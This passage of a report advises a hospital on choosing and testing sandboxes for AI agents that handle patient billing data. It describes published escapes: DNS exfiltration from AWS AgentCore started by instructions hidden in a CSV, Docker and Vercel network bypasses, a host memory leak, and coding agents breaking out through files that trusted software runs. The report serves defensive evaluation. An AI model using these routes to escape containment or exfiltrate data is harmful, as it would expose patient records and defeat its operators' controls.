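Modal runs a private bug bounty programme that pays outside researchers who report flaws. Participants have to work in a specially named account so Modal can recognise their activity. The programme could let the hospital's testers look for flaws in Modal's platform, but it doesn't clearly permit them to run the hospital's full test plan, and it wouldn't produce a report on the hospital's own configuration. Vercel has offered $1 million in a public hacking challenge for its sandbox. A challenge like this can attract more skilled attackers than a hospital could hire, but if nobody wins, that would show little by itself, as with any run of failed escapes.

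### Evidence to request before signing

Some of the most useful documents are not public. E2B, for example, provides its SOC 2 report and penetration-test report only under a non-disclosure agreement. The hospital should ask any vendor for:

- a BAA that names the sandbox product, lists every excluded feature and overrides the standard terms
- the full SOC 2 Type II report, including the services and dates it covers, any failed controls, and the duties it assigns to customers
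- the latest penetration-test report, with the tester's name, the date, and whether anyone tried to reach the host or another customer's data from inside a sandbox
- proof that the vendor fixed the serious findings
- a list of subcontractors that could handle the data, including the cloud company
- the isolation technology that the hospital's own sandboxes will use, since some vendors offer more than one
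- retention periods for disks, snapshots, logs and backups, and a description of how the vendor deletes them
- the time limit for reporting a breach, and whether the vendor reports blocked attacks
- written permission for the hospital's tests, or the vendor's own results for any boundary the hospital may not test
- for card data, the PCI attestation and the results of tests on the separation between customers

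The penetration-test report is the most important document to read closely. A test of the vendor's website and login system is useful, but it doesn't show whether code can get out of a sandbox. If nobody has tried to break out of the sandbox and the vendor won't let the hospital try, the hospital should choose another vendor or send only rows that would do little harm if a stranger read them.

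## Flaws found in vendor sandboxes

Since September 2025, researchers have reported flaws in sandboxes from AWS, Vercel, Docker and several makers of coding agents. In one case, code in a microVM read the host's memory. The other flaws let data leave over the network, sent keys to the wrong server, or let an agent use trusted software outside the sandbox to do things the agent couldn't do itself. The hospital can turn most of these cases into tests of its own sandbox.

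### AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter

AgentCore Code Interpreter is an AWS service that runs code for agents and chatbots. Customers choose one of three network modes, and AWS described Sandbox mode as "complete isolation with no external access".

BeyondTrust's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter’s ‘Sandbox’ mode allows DNS queries* (2026) explains that code in this mode could still look up public domain names. The security company's researchers sent data out in the lookups and commands back in the replies, which gave them remote control of the interpreter. Their demonstration started with instructions hidden in a CSV file.

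The attack could reach far more than the files in the sandbox, because the interpreter has a role in the customer's AWS account. The default role in AWS's starter toolkit could read every storage bucket in the account and every password in its secrets store, and had full access to its DynamoDB databases. If the hospital kept its patient accounts in one of these places and used that role, a hijacked script could have read all 600,000 of them. BeyondTrust's demonstration extracted invented customer details, payment keys and revenue figures.

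BeyondTrust reported the flaw on 1 September 2025, and AWS reproduced it three days later. AWS deployed a fix on 1 November but had rolled it back by 17 November "due to other factors". In December it decided not to fix the flaw and instead changed the documentation to describe "limited external network access". AWS rated the flaw's severity 7.5 out of 10 and sent the researcher a $100 gift card for its merchandise shop.

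AWS said publicly that its services were "operating as expected" and that Sandbox mode needed name lookups to reach S3, its storage service. That doesn't explain why the sandbox could also look up an attacker's addresses. AWS recommended VPC mode for complete isolation. In that mode customers connect the interpreter to their own private network and control its lookups, but they have more to set up.

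BeyondTrust published its findings on 16 March 2026. AWS closed the channel on 15 April, 30 days later and seven and a half months after the original report. Many pages still call the flaw unpatched, including Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms* and OECD's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter Vulnerability Enables Data Exfiltration via DNS*. BeyondTrust announces the fix at the top of its own page but has left in older advice further down saying there isn't one.

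A single DNS lookup would have revealed the gap. From inside the sandbox, the tester looks up a name under a domain they control, then checks the log of that domain's DNS server for the query. The log is essential because the connection appeared to fail from inside the sandbox. The hospital should also repeat the check regularly, because a test in early November might have found the route closed, and it was open again two weeks later.

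### Docker Sandboxes and an empty allowlist

Docker's sandbox product for agents had a similar gap. It was supposed to limit outgoing web traffic to an allowlist, but its DNS server forwarded lookups for any name, whether or not it was on the list, according to OSV's *Docker Sandboxes network egress allowlist bypass via unfiltered DNS resolution* (2026). Code in the sandbox could therefore use these lookups to send out anything it could read. Docker treated this as a vulnerability and issued a record for it in June 2026. The lookup test for AgentCore would have found this flaw too.

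In December 2026, Docker fixed another flaw in the same product, in how it handled credentials. The Hacker News' *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious AI Agent Kit Updates Steal Developers' API* (2026) reports that a malicious update to a third-party agent kit the developer had already approved could redirect the developer's API keys to an attacker's server. A tester could check for this by approving a harmless kit, updating it to send a fake key to a new destination, and seeing whether the key arrives.

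Anthropic's sandbox software had a flaw that matters for the billing script, which needs no network access. According to the documentation, an empty list of allowed domains would block all traffic, but it actually turned the restrictions off. A single attempt to reach a public site with the list empty would have exposed this. VPNCentral's *Claude Code sandbox bypass could expose credentials and source code* describes a later flaw, caused by a different mistake, that also weakened the network restrictions. It advises users to update, and to run high-risk agents behind a separate layer of isolation or network control.

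### Vercel's network filter

Vercel says that customers can choose which domains a sandbox may reach and that it blocks everything else. Vercel's *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* adds that the firewall applies the same policy to DNS lookups, which would have prevented the leak in AgentCore.

In October 2026, the security startup AIR described a way around this filter. Code in the sandbox could send a specially made digital certificate to an approved server, which could then contact the attacker's server and pass on data while handling the certificate (Smalley, 2026, *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*). The sandbox's firewall didn't block this because the sandbox itself never connected to a forbidden address.

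Any data the code could read was at risk. For the billing script, that would be the forty rows. Passwords that Vercel's firewall adds to requests should have been safer.

AIR's technology chief, Niv Hoffman, said that Vercel needed time because it wasn't yet clear how to patch the flaw. Vercel didn't immediately respond to Smalley's request for comment, so this explanation comes from AIR, which found the flaw. AIR found no sign that anyone had exploited it but couldn't rule it out. As of early December, neither company appears to have announced a fix.

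The hospital's planned test through an allowed service might have caught this leak, but only if the testers had thought of certificates and watched their own listening server. A firewall between the sandbox and the approved server would have recorded only permitted traffic.

AIR's method shouldn't work if the hospital blocks all of the billing script's outgoing connections, because no approved server is left to pass the data on. Vercel's strictest mode blocks all outgoing connections, including DNS lookups. An agent that needs an outside service can't use this mode, so its operator has to limit the data in the sandbox instead.

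### PwnEscape

Vercel's $1 million challenge, which ran from 18 August to 1 September 2026, also tested the microVM. Vercel said it assumed that sandboxed code was fully hostile and fully controlled the microVM's own kernel. Its technology chief had recently used an AI model with no safeguards to attack the sandbox, and the model hadn't escaped.

Yibelo reports in *PwnEscape* that the security firm pwn.ai found a serious flaw within three days. The host's kernel carries a microVM's network packets, and the flaw in its networking code let specially made packets return pieces of the host's memory. The team used GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the reasoning, while people directed the work and checked the results.

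The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) reports that Vercel confirmed this leak of host memory on its live sandboxes. Each packet could carry about 32 bytes, so 250 packets could carry about 8,000 bytes, as much data as the forty accounts contain. Yibelo also crashed the host and took control of it on computers that pwn.ai had set up to match Vercel's, but stressed that this was a laboratory result. Vercel said that nobody in the challenge had shown they could read a customer's files, secrets or application data.

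Vercel's chief executive confirmed the finding on 3 October, according to Firerun's *Vercel Confirms a KVM Zero-Day Found by Its Sandbox Bounty* (2026), which also cites a report that the company paid $50,000, its maximum for one flaw. The chief executive called it a flaw in KVM, the hypervisor, but the later technical accounts place it in the kernel's networking code. This distinction matters to a hospital that rents from another provider, because many cloud companies rely on the same code. Yibelo credits Vercel with protecting its customers quickly and warning other affected providers.

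By mid-October, the Linux kernel had a fix, which its author, a Red Hat engineer, called "a defence in depth measure". It adds a check at five places in the networking code, though a fuller check would run earlier, when packets enter the kernel. The fix protects only hosts where a vendor has installed it.

A hospital's routine tests would almost certainly have missed this flaw. Yibelo found no configuration mistakes and described the sandbox as better protected than the industry norm. The hospital can ask its vendor when it installed the fix on the hosts that run patient data. It could also ask for a microVM with no network card, which would probably have kept the hostile packets away from the faulty code.

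### Coding agents and the software around them

Hospital engineers might use a coding agent to build a billing system. The agent usually works in a project folder on the engineer's own computer, and its sandbox is meant to let it change that folder while protecting everything else.

*The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) describes seven ways to get past the sandboxes in four products: Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In most cases, the agent wrote a file it was allowed to write, and trusted software outside the sandbox later ran the file or followed instructions in it.

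| Product | What went wrong | Status in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | A Python add-on ran a program that the agent had altered | Fixed |
| Cursor | The editor didn't recognise a Git folder under another name, and its Git add-on ran a command from it | Fixed |
| Cursor | The editor ran a command from a settings file in the project | Fixed |
| Antigravity | The editor later ran a task that the agent had written | Google accepted the report but lowered its rating |
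| Antigravity | The sandbox blocked a list of dangerous features, and the list was incomplete | Google accepted the report but lowered its rating |
| Codex | The sandbox approved a command by its name without checking its options | Fixed, and OpenAI paid a bounty |
| Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI | The agent could give orders to Docker, which runs outside the sandbox | Fixed |

An engineer's computer often holds source code and cloud keys and has access to live systems. Someone who hijacked the coding agent through a malicious project file could therefore reach the hospital's data without attacking the billing agent's sandbox.

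Google downgraded both reports because, it said, the attack was difficult to carry out, as the victim would have to trust a malicious project or fall for a trick. But engineers often open unfamiliar projects, so that difficulty is weak reassurance when the computer can reach patient data. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports that Google then "moved on". Cohen and colleagues list no fix for either flaw.

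To check for this problem, the testers would list every program outside the sandbox that reads files the agent can write. They would then put a harmless marker in each type of file and see whether any of those programs acts on it. The same check is useful for the billing agent because its results pass to the harness and eventually to a clerk's computer.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Boundary that failed | Time from report to fix | Would stronger computer isolation have helped? |
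|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCore | Network | Seven and a half months | No |
| Docker, name lookups | Network | Not stated | No |
| Docker, agent kits | Credentials | Not stated | No |
| Anthropic's empty allowlist | Network | Not stated | No |
| Vercel's filter | Network | No fix announced by early December | No |
| PwnEscape | Computation | About two months at most | Yes, a dedicated host would have had no other customers |
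| Coding agents | Computation, through shared files | Not stated | Only if the surrounding software was isolated too |

AgentCore and Vercel Sandbox both run code in Firecracker microVMs, which BeyondTrust praised AWS for using, but these didn't stop the network leaks.

Moving only the coding agent into a microVM wouldn't have fixed the file problem either if the editor on the engineer's computer still opened the same project folder. Moving the editor and its add-ons into the microVM too would have contained most of the damage, as long as the microVM held no important keys.

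Publicity seems to have sped up the AgentCore fix. AWS had known about the flaw for more than six months when BeyondTrust published it, then fixed it within 30 days. A hospital can't count on a quick fix, even from a large vendor that has reproduced the problem. It needs to be able to cut off the sandbox's network, move the work elsewhere or go back to manual billing while a flaw is unfixed. It should also watch for changes in the vendor's documentation, because AWS withdrew a security promise without changing the product.

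### Who finds these flaws

The main groups that found these flaws all have something to sell. BeyondTrust sells access-control tools, Cohen and colleagues promote Pillar Security's monitoring product in the article that reports their findings, AIR is a security startup, and pwn.ai sells penetration tests. This gives them reason both to look for real flaws and to exaggerate what the flaws mean.

Most of the technical findings are well supported because the vendors confirmed them. AWS reproduced the AgentCore leak, Vercel confirmed the memory leak, and Google accepted both Antigravity reports. AIR's finding has less support because AIR is the only source for Vercel's position.

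The broader conclusions deserve more doubt. The head of Acalvio, another security company, told Infosecurity Magazine that the AgentCore leak showed that controls at the sandbox's edge are "architecturally insufficient" for agents, but AWS closed the leak a month later by improving that kind of control.

These cases also can't show how often sandboxes fail. Nobody has published the number of sandboxes that researchers examined without finding anything, and vendors may fix some flaws without announcing them. Vercel appears twice here partly because it offered up to $1 million to people who could break its product. A vendor with no published flaws may have a better sandbox, or researchers may not have looked as hard. The hospital should ask such a vendor who has tried to break its sandbox, and how long the vendor took to fix what they found.
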